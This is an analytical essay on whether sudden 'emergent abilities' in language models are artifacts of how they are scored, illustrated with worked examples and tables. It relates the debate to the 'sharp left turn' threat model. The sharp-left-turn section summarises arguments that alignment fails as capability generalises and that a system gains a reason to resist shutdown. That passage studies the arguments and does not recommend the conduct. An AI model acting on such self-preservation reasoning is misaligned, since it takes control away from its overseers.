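# Emergent Abilities as a Measurement Artifact, and What the Debate Means for Experiments on Sudden Capability Generalization

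## What are an emergent ability and a sharp left turn?

Emergent abilities of large language models are skills that larger models have and small models lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. The models learn to predict text, and developers make them larger by giving them more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more text and more computation. Since 2023 researchers have disputed whether skills arrive suddenly as models grow or only appear to because of how people score the models. The dispute matters for AI safety because of a separate idea, the sharp left turn. This is a hypothesized rapid gain in a system's general capability that causes the methods that kept it aligned (acting as its developers intend) to stop working. An experiment that looks for such a turn has to plot test scores against model size or training time, and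 researchers disagree about whether sudden jumps in those curves reflect sudden changes in the models.

### Scaling laws and logarithmic axes

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, the loss on it is about 0.11. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6.

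Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that this loss falls predictably, as a power law, with model size, dataset size and training compute, with some of these trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. A power law means that every tenfold increase multiplies the loss by the same factor. For example, if a tenfold increase in parameters cuts the loss by 15%, the next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 15%. A model with N parameters has loss L(N) = (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is a negative number. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out that it is still unclear why the loss behaves this way, so the law is based on observation and has not been derived from how the models work.

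Charts of scaling use logarithmic axes, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so one billion, ten billion and a hundred billion parameters are evenly spaced. When both axes are logarithmic, a power law becomes a straight line, since log L = α(log N − log c), and a researcher can extend the line through the small models' results to forecast a large model's. Charts of emergent abilities usually have a logarithmic axis for scale and a linear one for the score, which affects what looks sudden.

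### The 2022 definition

Scores on particular tasks do not always follow the loss. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases and called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near random guessing up to some threshold of scale, then rises well above chance. One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models score close to zero on it over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improve sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models do the same at 68 billion.

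Word in Context, another of their cases, shows how wrong a forecast can be. The test checks whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one worked example, and GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later passed the test at 540 billion parameters without the architectural change they had proposed.

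The threshold for an ability, though, depends on the model family and its training recipe. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beats chance but the larger GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) do not. They suggest better training data and architectural differences as possible reasons, but nobody had run the very expensive comparison needed to settle the question.

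Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, identified two properties in the 2022 definition. Sharpness means that an ability goes from absent to present seemingly instantaneously, and unpredictability means that it does so at a scale nobody foresaw. The definition conflates the two by inferring that an ability "cannot be predicted" because small models lack it. But a change can have one property without the other. Water boils sharply and predictably, while a skill could grow slowly over a hundredfold increase in scale without anybody having expected it to grow at all. The inference also depends on which measurement is extrapolated. Scores that are all zero give no basis for a forecast, but another measurement of the same small models might. Schaeffer and colleagues claim that the choice of metric produces both properties in most reported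 cases, and other researchers reply that some jumps remain under smoother metrics.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) objects to how the word "emergence" is used. It argues that in physics, emergence means that a system allows a new, simpler description that ignores microscopic detail and still predicts well. Fluid dynamics, for example, describes molecules through bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass, without tracking any particle's position. This definition doesn't require an abrupt change. The paper would reserve the term for cases where good performance comes with new simplified representations inside the network, which a curve of test scores cannot establish. This seems right about physics, but the literature on language models has settled on the 2022 sense, which is the one at issue in the debate about sudden jumps.

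### Five ways to score an answer

Suppose a model has to add 347 and 285, and each digit is one token. The right answer is 632, but the model writes 642.

Exact match gives 1 if the whole output equals the target and 0 otherwise, so here it gives 0. Token edit distance is the fewest tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the target. Here it is 1, and lower is better. Log-probability is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each correct digit, given the correct digits before it, so it doesn't depend on the answer the model wrote. Dividing this sum by the number of tokens and flipping the sign gives the cross-entropy loss on the target.

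The other two metrics need a list of options, say 632, 642, 532 and 732. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on DeepMind's Gopher model, describes the usual procedure, in which the option with the highest log-probability counts as the model's choice and the model writes nothing. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if that option is correct and 0 if not. The Brier score is the squared distance between the model's probabilities for the options and a distribution with probability 1 on the correct option and 0 on the others. Lower is better here too.

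The table shows scores for two invented models whose most likely answer is 642. The weaker model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5 to the three correct digits, and 0.30, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.15 to the four options. The stronger model assigns 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 to the digits, and 0.39, 0.41, 0.10 and 0.10 to the options.

| Metric | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
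| Token edit distance | 1 | 1 |
| Log-probability | −2.81 | −1.24 |
| Multiple-choice grade | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.695 | 0.560 |

The stronger model is nearly five times as likely to produce the right answer when sampled, but exact match and multiple-choice grade do not reflect this difference. Log-probability and the Brier score do, because they are continuous metrics, so a small change in the model's probabilities changes them only slightly. Token edit distance changes in whole steps on a single answer and becomes smooth only when averaged over many questions or many sampled answers. Unlike exact match, it gives partial credit, so an answer with one wrong digit scores better than an answer with three.

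Wei and colleagues knew that metrics without partial credit can hide gradual improvement. On six of their emergent tasks, they found that cross-entropy loss was already improving among small models whose scores on the ordinary metrics stayed close to random. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation for emergence, partly because emergence also appeared on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

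### Jumps, kinks and steep rises

A curve of score against model size can change suddenly in at least three ways. In a jump, the score goes from one value to another, and no model of intermediate size would score in between. At a kink, the curve is unbroken but its slope changes abruptly. In a steep rise, the score increases quickly without a jump or a kink.

The difference matters because a steep rise may look like a jump or a kink when there are few models to plot. Krakauer and colleagues cite accuracy on three-digit addition of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. A jump, a kink at 13 billion and a smooth S-shaped curve could each fit those three points. Telling them apart would require models of intermediate size, but the figures include none between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a thirteenfold gap. Calling an ability "present" also takes considerable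 judgment. Wei and colleagues date the emergence of three-digit addition and subtraction in GPT-3 to 13 billion parameters, where accuracy on addition is only 8%.

How steep the curve looks depends partly on the scale used for model size. In this example, accuracy climbs by about 21 percentage points per tenfold increase in size between the two smaller models and by about 64 between the two larger ones, so the line bends sharply upward on a logarithmic axis. Per billion parameters, accuracy climbs by 1 point at first and by 0.44 afterwards, so the same three points bend downward on an ordinary axis. A true jump or kink would appear on both axes, because switching between them stretches the curve smoothly and cannot create or remove a break.

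Numerical measures of suddenness do not solve this problem. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) traces early attempts to BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests, which offered two indicators called linearity and breakthroughness. Schaeffer and colleagues reuse a score from the BIG-Bench work that divides the total gain across a model family by the typical step from one model to the next (the square root of the median squared step). Five models scoring 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80% get a 4, while five scoring 1, 2, 3, 4 and 80% get a 79. The score is useful for finding suspicious curves, but the second family would get a 79 whether performance jumped or rose steeply between the last two models. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore treat a high score as only suggesting emergence.

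### The sharp left turn

The phrase "sharp left turn" comes from *A central AI alignment problem*, a 2022 post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. Soares expects that a team will at some point build a system that generalizes far beyond its training, well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without explicit training for its most skilled feats. He predicts that, at the same time, its alignment will turn out to have been shallow.

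His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success in passing on one's genes. It gave them hunger and a sex drive, which worked well enough while nobody could reason about fitness. When humans became able to reason about it, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they even invented condoms. He also makes an argument that does not depend on biology. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because those lessons have a common logical structure, so learning systems tend towards general competence. That competence can serve many different goals, and no comparable force pulls a system's goals towards what its developers want. A competent system also has a reason to resist some of the constraints that training gave it, because almost any goal is easier to reach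 if nobody shuts the system down.

Two of Soares's footnotes matter for testing this. He is not talking about an AI that rewrites itself, since humans outstripped other animals without doing so. He also expects systems to improve on various alignment metrics before the turn, so rising scores would not count against his hypothesis. In his view, they will create a false sense of security. A better technical understanding of intelligence might count against it, as might seeing systems pass certain capability thresholds with no turn, though he admits he cannot yet name the thresholds. This makes the hypothesis rather hard to refute in advance, as he more or less concedes.

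Vika Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, made the idea easier to examine by splitting it into separate claims:

- Claim 1: an AI system's capabilities generalize to many domains outside its training. Two optional additions make the threat worse. Under 1a, capabilities in different domains generalize at the same time. Under 1b, they do so in a discrete phase transition and not continuously.
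- Claim 2: alignment techniques that worked before the transition fail during it.
- Claim 3: humans cannot prevent or correct this, either because it goes too fast for them to notice or because they notice and cannot make progress on alignment in time.

Only claim 1b, which is optional, and the "too fast to notice" branch of claim 3 explicitly involve sudden change. They suggest that 1b could happen without sudden learning. A system might improve steadily at many skills while the lack of one other skill holds them all back, and then acquire that skill. Their example is situational awareness, a system's understanding of what it is and how its training and deployment work.

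### The dispute over the evolutionary argument

Most of the argument since has been about whether human evolution provides useful evidence about AI training. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope (2023) argues that it doesn't, because human capabilities grew suddenly when culture removed a bottleneck specific to evolution. Without culture, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Pope estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates per generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. Pope thinks AI developers have no comparable gain available, because they already put most of their compute into one large training run instead of spreading it over millions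 of short-lived learners.

Pope thinks AI systems that contribute to AI research could produce "a sharp upwards kink" in progress, and that systems that gather their own training data could also speed it up. He generally expects alignment techniques to keep working through such advances, except those that depend on a model's internal structure. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent capability advances, and foresees no catastrophic interference between any pair, only problems that ordinary engineering can fix. He proposes testing this by choosing an alignment technique and a capability advance at random, applying both, and measuring whether the alignment technique gets worse.

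Defenders of the sharp left turn can give up natural selection as a model for AI training and keep most of their conclusion. They argue that humans got ahead not only by passing on ideas, but also by judging which ideas hold together and building on those. An AI system that did all of this unaided would keep discovering new options, and so would keep entering situations its training never covered. Experience would correct its false beliefs and failed plans in any situation, but nothing in nature would correct a goal that had drifted from what the developers wanted. Optimists reply that it is easier to have a preference about an outcome than to know how to bring it about. A person with no idea how to make a plague can firmly oppose making one, and an AI that has learned such preferences could apply them to things nobody yet knows how to do. Much then depends on how closely people supervise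 the learning, and on this both sides are extrapolating from systems unlike the ones they are arguing about.

Little of this involves a jump. Soares describes the human precedent as "sharply kinked" capability curves, Pope also uses the word "kink", and a defender can hold that the transition would take a couple of years and many training runs. Claims about emergent abilities are much narrower, since they concern one ability, such as three-digit addition, along one axis, which may be model size, training time or the amount of data. A sharp left turn also requires capabilities to improve across many domains and alignment to fail. If GPT-3's arithmetic did jump, we could not infer from that whether bioengineering would jump with it, or whether the model would become harder to control. If the jump was an artifact of the metric, that weakens the case for 1b and removes one reason to fear that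 a change will come too fast to notice. It does not affect claims 1 and 2, because the argument about the well does not rely on benchmark curves.

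## How can a metric turn smooth improvement into a jump?

A metric can make smooth improvement look like a jump if its score is a strongly curved function of something that improves steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues show this with a small mathematical model in which the language models improve smoothly, yet the plotted scores look like the published cases of emergence. Small test sets and too few large models make the effect worse.

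### From a smooth loss to a steep curve

The derivation starts from the power law for the loss of a model with N parameters, loss(N) = (N/c)^α. Schaeffer and colleagues use it only for illustration, and another smooth decline would do. Because the loss on a token is a negative logarithm, an exponential turns it back into p, the probability of the correct token:

p(N) = exp(−loss(N)) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

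As the loss falls towards zero, p climbs smoothly towards 1. Now take a task whose answers are L tokens long and score it by exact match. The model has to get every token right. If each token is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is p multiplied by itself L times:

exact match ≈ p^L

Token edit distance adds up the errors instead of multiplying the successes. Each of the L tokens is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected number of wrong tokens is:

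edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

Both formulas leave out tokens that the model adds or omits, which Schaeffer and colleagues do not try to model.

The table shows this calculation for 20-token answers. The model sizes are invented. They are based on a smallest model of a billion parameters and an α of −0.5, which means that quadrupling the parameters halves the loss.

| Parameters | Loss per token | p | Exact match | Edit distance |
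|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.223 | 0.80 | 1% | 4.0 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.105 | 0.90 | 12% | 2.0 |
| 19 billion | 0.051 | 0.95 | 36% | 1.0 |
| 493 billion | 0.010 | 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

From the first row to the second, p rises by 10 percentage points and exact match by 11. From the third row to the fourth, p rises by only 4 points, but exact match rises by 46. Nothing in the loss column indicates that the two larger models had learned something the smallest had not, although someone who saw only the exact-match column might think so.

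Whether longer answers make the curve sharper depends on what is on the horizontal axis. They do if the axis is p. *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the theoretical computer science blog Windows on Theory, gives the example of tossing k coins. As the chance of heads on one coin goes up, the chance that all k coins land heads rises more abruptly when k is larger. If the axis is the logarithm of model size, the power-law model gives a curve of the same shape for every answer length. Exact match is then exp(−L(N/c)^α), and multiplying (N/c)^α by L has the same effect as making c larger. The curve for 20-token answers is therefore the one-token curve shifted to the right, to models 400 times larger if α is −0.5.

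The low end of that shape is extremely flat. A model in the same invented family with 100 million parameters would have a p of 0.49 and would get about one question in 1.3 million fully right. With 20-token answers, the flat stretch falls among the small models in the family, which a researcher would use for a forecast, whereas with one-token answers it falls among models too small to be worth plotting.

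### Thresholds and mixed questions

Multiple-choice grade works differently, since there may be only one token to get right. If a question has two options and the model's probability for the correct one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the grade goes from 0 to 1, while the Brier score falls only from 0.52 to 0.48. Windows on Theory compares this to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump grows steadily, but her chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

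Zhao (2026) puts the same point in a formula in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning. A model at scale s has a hidden continuous score Z on each question, and the test result is the share of questions on which Z exceeds a threshold τ. Even if the distribution of Z shifts smoothly with s, that share can change sharply.

How sharply the average score rises depends on how closely the questions cluster in difficulty for the model. Suppose the probabilities on the correct option follow a bell curve across questions, and their average rises from 0.45 to 0.55. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the share of questions above 0.5 goes from under 1% to over 99%. If it is 0.2, the share goes only from 40% to 60%. A threshold can therefore explain a jump in an average over many questions only if the questions reach it at roughly the same model size, which researchers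 can check.

A sudden rise can also come from the mix of questions, even if the metric doesn't cause it. Zhao points out that if accuracy on easy questions falls or stops improving while accuracy on hard ones rises, the overall score can stay flat and then rise sharply. For example, suppose half of a test is easy and half is hard. Over three model sizes, accuracy on the easy half goes 80%, 70%, 70%, and on the hard half 10%, 20%, 40%. The overall score is 45%, 45%, 55%, so improvement seems to begin only with the largest model, although accuracy on the hard half rose with each increase in size.

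### Small test sets and missing models

Accuracy on a test with n questions can only be a multiple of 1/n. Schaeffer and colleagues call this the resolution of the test and compare it to estimating a coin's bias. After one toss, the estimate can only be 0 or 1, and after F tosses it can't be finer than 1/F.

On a test of 100 questions, the lowest possible score above zero is 1%. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% will fail all 100 about 90% of the time, because 0.999^100 is about 0.905. It will then score zero, the same as a model that cannot do the task at all. A researcher would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

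This problem is severe for exact match on long answers, because moderate differences between weak models become differences between tiny success rates. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.6 on 20-token answers, the exact-match rate grows 38-fold, but only from one in a million to one in 27,000. On a test of 1,000 questions, both models would almost certainly score zero. The expected edit distance falls from 10 to 8, and fifty questions would be plenty to show that difference. Scores of zero may therefore mean that the small models lack the ability entirely, or only that the test had too few questions to detect it.

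The shortage of large models affects the other end of the curve. In the invented family above, exact match climbs fastest on a logarithmic axis when it is at about 37%, close to the 19-billion-parameter model's score. Without that model, the scores are 1%, 12% and 82%, so exact match rises by 70 percentage points between two neighbouring models. Real families have gaps like this. The four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered to outside researchers in March 2023 had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the largest was 26 times the size of the next.

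### Are token errors independent?

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, and in an appendix that a constant error rate per token is also "empirically false". They keep both assumptions because the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

When a model samples an answer, the probability of producing exactly the target is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the correct tokens before it. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds however much the errors depend on each other. But using one average p in place of all those different probabilities can give the wrong exact-match rate. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a p of 0.99, and half are hard, with a p of 0.81. The average is 0.90, which for 20-token answers gives an exact-match rate of 0.90^20, or 12%. The real rate is 42%, because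 the model gets 82% of the easy questions right and 1.5% of the hard ones.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026) later tested the assumption on newer models in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks, including addition, multiplication, reversing a list and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and varied the length of each task. They report that (1 − r)^L, where r is a fixed error rate per token, does not fit the results well.

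They blame the attention mechanism, the part of the network that weights earlier tokens by relevance. Slight errors in its parameters give some weight to irrelevant tokens, these contributions build up over a long input, and the model outputs a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Since the same faulty parameters operate at every position, errors at different positions are correlated. Their replacement formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and a count q of the directions in which an error can plausibly go. For a task of length c:

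accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. When q is 2, the formula reduces to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). Accuracy stays close to 100% on short tasks, then falls as a power of the length, more slowly than p^L. The formula fits most of Raju and Netrapalli's results well but fails completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They suspect the model switches between methods of adding depending on the length of the numbers. When their prompt prescribed one method, the formula fitted again.

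They did not vary model size, but we can calculate what would happen if a larger model simply had less noise. With q at 2 and c at 20, cutting r from 0.25 to 0.025, then to 0.0025 and 0.00025, raises accuracy from 1% to 10%, 63% and nearly 100%. This would also look sudden on a chart, so the argument for a metric artifact does not depend on independent errors. The low end is less flat than under p^L, though, because accuracy at first grows almost tenfold with each tenfold cut in noise. If errors work this way, small models should succeed more often than Schaeffer and colleagues' formula implies, and some of those successes should show up in an ordinary test.

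*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested the related assumption that accuracy is the same at every step of a long task. Models were given a list that paired common words with numbers, then one word per turn, and were asked for a running total. Nearly all the models were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best of those answering without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. If accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, the share of attempts without a mistake would have fallen to one half only after about 69 turns, which is ln(0.5)/ln(0.99).

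Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, and Sinha and colleagues found two reasons by editing the record of earlier turns. Even with every past mistake corrected, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, so the decline is partly due to the length of the record itself. Inserting mistakes lowered accuracy further, and the more they inserted, the more it fell. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reason at length before answering.

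These effects bias predictions of the exact-match score in opposite directions. If accuracy declines over the course of an answer, measuring p on the first token and raising it to the power L gives too high a prediction. But if one mistake leads to others, mistakes are concentrated in answers that have already failed. More answers are then entirely correct than raising the average p to the power L would predict.

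The formula also treats every token as equally hard. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that perhaps 5–10% of tokens depend on distant context and account for most of the risk of error, while the others become easier as the text goes on. If a 20-token answer has two such tokens, each with a p of 0.90, and the rest are nearly certain, the model gets about 81% of answers fully right, rather than the 12% the formula gives when every token has a p of 0.90. Arbuzov and colleagues based their argument on other people's results and did not measure error rates themselves on any single benchmark. Their account also seems to fit ordinary prose better than arithmetic, where nearly every digit has to be worked out.

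I would not use p^L to calculate an exact-match score from an average loss, because the result can be wrong by a factor of three or more in either direction. But p^L correctly shows that requiring a fully correct answer turns a smooth curve into a steep one, and the alternatives to p^L also produce a steep curve.

### The evidence from GPT-3, BIG-Bench and LaMDA

Schaeffer and colleagues drew three predictions from their model. Switching to a linear or continuous metric should make an emergent ability disappear. Adding test questions should show that small models score above zero even under exact match. Longer answers should lower exact-match accuracy geometrically but raise edit distance roughly in proportion to length.

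They tested these predictions on the four GPT-3 models, using two tasks that earlier work had presented as emergent: multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Each prompt included two worked examples. Under exact match, performance seemed to jump suddenly when the answer had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement was gradual. With extra questions, every model, including the smallest, scored above chance. The effects of answer length were also roughly as predicted.

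This is good evidence that these curves look sudden because of exact match and the size of the test, but weaker evidence that the models' underlying abilities didn't change suddenly. Four points, with a 26-fold gap before the last, can lie close to a smooth curve even if the true curve has a kink. Edit distance also rewards some progress that has little to do with arithmetic, such as learning how many digits an answer should have. A model could improve steadily at that and still learn to carry digits abruptly.

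For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues mostly had to rely on published scores, so they turned to BIG-Bench. They reasoned that a real emergent ability should appear under every reasonable metric, while an artifact should appear only under some. Using the earlier score for flagging suspicious curves, they found possible emergence under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In a list annotated by hand by Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper that defined emergent abilities, emergence occurred under only 4 of the 39, and multiple-choice grade and exact match accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

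These numbers are less striking than they look. Judging by their names, about eight of the 39 metrics measure bias or stereotyping, and nobody would expect a skill to emerge under those. The 92% is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench tasks use these two metrics. If most tasks use one of them, most cases of emergence would occur under them even if the metric made no difference.

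The LaMDA test avoids this problem because it holds the tasks and the models fixed. Schaeffer and colleagues picked tasks on which LaMDA showed an emergent ability under multiple-choice grade. When they looked at the same tasks under the Brier score, the emergent abilities disappeared. I find this more convincing than the counts of metrics, although a Brier score can improve merely because a model has become less sure of a wrong option.

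Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced emergent abilities in image models, where, as far as they knew, nobody had reported any. One experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. As the networks grew, the average error in the rebuilt images fell smoothly. They then defined a new metric, the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff. For some cutoffs, this share rose sharply at a certain network size. In two other experiments, networks classified handwritten characters or digits. Accuracy on single images rose in the usual way, but when a network got credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

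The jump was inevitable with the digits because the test images are independent of one another, so the chance of getting all K right is exactly p^K, where p is the accuracy on a single image. The experiments prove that a metric can make a smoothly improving network convincingly appear to have an emergent ability, but we can't tell from them how many of the published cases in language models arose this way.

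### How far the claim goes

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages. In their limitations section, they say outright that they are not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities. They also accept that some abilities might really appear abruptly, for instance because the power law itself has a break. Their wording became only slightly more careful between the preprint and the published paper. In both, they open one figure caption by stating that the researcher's choice of metric creates emergent abilities. They repeated this at the end of the preprint caption, but ended the published one by saying that the choice of metric can explain the observations, with no need for fundamental changes in the models.

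They also raise the problem of multiple comparisons. If people look at enough curves, a few will seem to jump by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, and both versions of the paper put the number of combinations at around a million. But the product of those figures is 88,000, and even that is probably too high, because it assumes every task uses every metric.

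The mistake matters somewhat. If each curve has a 1 in 10,000 chance of jumping by luck, we would expect about nine false jumps among 88,000 independent curves, so the warning still holds. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, we would expect about ten among a million curves but fewer than one among 88,000, with a 41% chance of none. Nobody has measured the real rate, so the argument is a reason to check individual cases, not an estimate of how many are false.

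Another objection is that exact match may be the right metric. Windows on Theory accepts the mathematics but denies that every emergent ability is a mirage, because many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require every step in a series to succeed. One wrong step can make all the later ones wrong. For such a task, the steep curve measures what the model can do for its user, which a partial-credit score would not.

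The post also gives a reason to doubt that smoother metrics would always help with forecasting. We may not know how to split a complex task into simpler, predictable parts, particularly before anyone has solved it. We could then forecast the loss perfectly and still not know which new tasks a model with ten times the compute will be able to do. This seems right to me, and it means that the two halves of the 2022 definition, sharpness and unpredictability, should be judged separately. Schaeffer and colleagues have a strong case that a score can rise sharply without a sharp change in the model. Their case against unpredictability holds only where someone has found a smooth measurement that reliably predicts the score people care about.

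### What rescaling can and cannot do

Everything so far has involved either a smooth rescaling or a threshold, and these have different powers. Let s be an underlying score, such as p, that varies with model size, and let f be a rescaling of it, such as f(s) = s^20. Assume that f is smooth, strictly increasing and never has a slope of zero. The chain rule of calculus gives the slope of the new curve:

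slope of f(s) = f′(s) × slope of s

Rescaling can change the steepness almost without limit because the factor f′(s) can be huge or tiny. For s^20, it is about 16.5 when s is 0.99 and about 0.00004 when s is 0.5. So the same small improvement in p raises exact match more than 400,000 times as much near the top of the range as in the middle.

But f′(s) is always positive, so the new curve rises and falls exactly where the old one does. Rescaling can't create or remove a kink either. If the slope of s changes abruptly from 1 to 3 at some model size, f′(s) is the same on both sides of that point, so the slope of the new curve also triples there. Likewise, f(s) skips from one value to another exactly where s does.

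Under Schaeffer and colleagues' model, then, exact match never produces a jump in the strict sense. It produces a steep rise, which looks like a jump when the test has few questions and the language models tested are far apart in scale. Enough questions and intermediate models would always reveal the smooth curve. If a break or kink still remained, something other than the formula p^L would have to be causing it.

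The condition about zero slope is needed because s^20 has zero slope at s = 0. If p stayed at 0 up to some size and then rose in a straight line, p would have a kink but p^20 would not. In practice, a slope close to zero has a similar effect. If p jumped from 0.3 to 0.5, exact match on 20 tokens would jump from about 3 in 100 billion to 1 in a million. No realistic test could detect that jump, so an insensitive metric can hide a real jump as well as exaggerate a smooth change.

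These rules do not apply to thresholds. A threshold metric is flat on either side of the cutoff and jumps at it, so it can turn a smooth change into a true jump, at least on a single question. The same is true of any safety test that counts an answer as misaligned once a judge score passes a cutoff. A threshold can also hide a jump. If the probability of the right option leaps from 0.10 to 0.40 on a two-option question, the multiple-choice grade is 0 both before and after.

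Two real metrics are often not rescalings of each other. Exact match and edit distance are both functions of p in the simplified model, but on a real test they depend on how the errors are spread over the questions. Suppose a model takes a two-question test and gets one digit wrong on each question, so its exact match is 0% and its average edit distance is 1. A larger model answers the first question perfectly but gets four digits wrong on the second. Its exact match is better, at 50%, but its average edit distance is worse, at 2.

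## Which jumps remain under continuous metrics?

Some sudden changes remain under continuous metrics, but most are kinks or steep rises, not jumps. In the best-documented case, models score no better than chance on two multiple-choice exams until their training loss falls to a certain level, and then improve steadily. Researchers have also found scores that fall before they rise, and abrupt changes within a single training run. In several of these cases, though, it is doubtful that the sudden change was in an ability.

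### Performance plotted against training loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plots performance against pre-training loss instead of model size. Pre-training loss is the cross-entropy loss on the large body of text that a model learns from first. Size alone is a poor guide to how much a model has learned, because a small model trained on plenty of good text can outperform a large one trained on less. For example, LLaMA-13B beats the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as law, history and computer science.

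Du and colleagues trained over 30 models from scratch, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, with the same architecture, tokenizer and mix of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 datasets covering six kinds of task in each language: trivia, common sense, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exams, and math word problems.

Three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. Du and colleagues tested a saved copy of each one, known as a checkpoint, about every 43 billion tokens. On each dataset, the three models' scores fell on the same curve when plotted against loss, so small and large models with equal loss scored about the same. Scores from the other 28 models, trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens, largely fell on the same curves.

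On eight datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the word problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to climb. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996 on the trivia dataset TriviaQA but only −0.804 on MMLU, where a lower loss did not raise scores for much of the training.

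Only three training runs provide evidence of what happens past this threshold, because the 28 smaller models all stayed close to chance on the four datasets. Two of the datasets, GSM8K and its translation, are also weak evidence against a metric artifact. Du and colleagues scored them by exact match, which can produce a long flat stretch at zero on its own.

"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Both improved once the pre-training loss fell below the same threshold as for accuracy. This can happen even if pre-training loss falls smoothly, because that loss is an average over every token in the training text, and the loss on exam answers may stay flat for a while. Schaeffer and colleagues' derivation assumes that the probability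 on the task itself rises smoothly, so it cannot establish that it does.

### What the Brier score rewards

On the two exams, the Brier score was already falling before the loss reached 2.2, which looks like the gradual improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues would predict. Du and colleagues deny that the models were getting better at the task. Each of the four options is correct equally often, so a model that can't tell which one is correct does best by giving each a probability of 0.25, for a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that always gives option A a probability of 1 is no better at the task, but it scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A fall from 1.5 to 0.75 may therefore only mean that a model has started to spread its probability more evenly across the options.

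The table compares five invented models on such a test. The first three ignore the question.

| Model | Accuracy | Average probability of correct option | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of option A | 25% | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| 0.7 on option A, 0.1 on each of the others | 25% | 0.25 | 1.02 |
| 0.25 on every option | 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 on its favourite, which is right 40% of the time | 40% | 0.28 | 0.72 |
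| Certain of its favourite, which is right 40% of the time | 40% | 0.40 | 1.20 |

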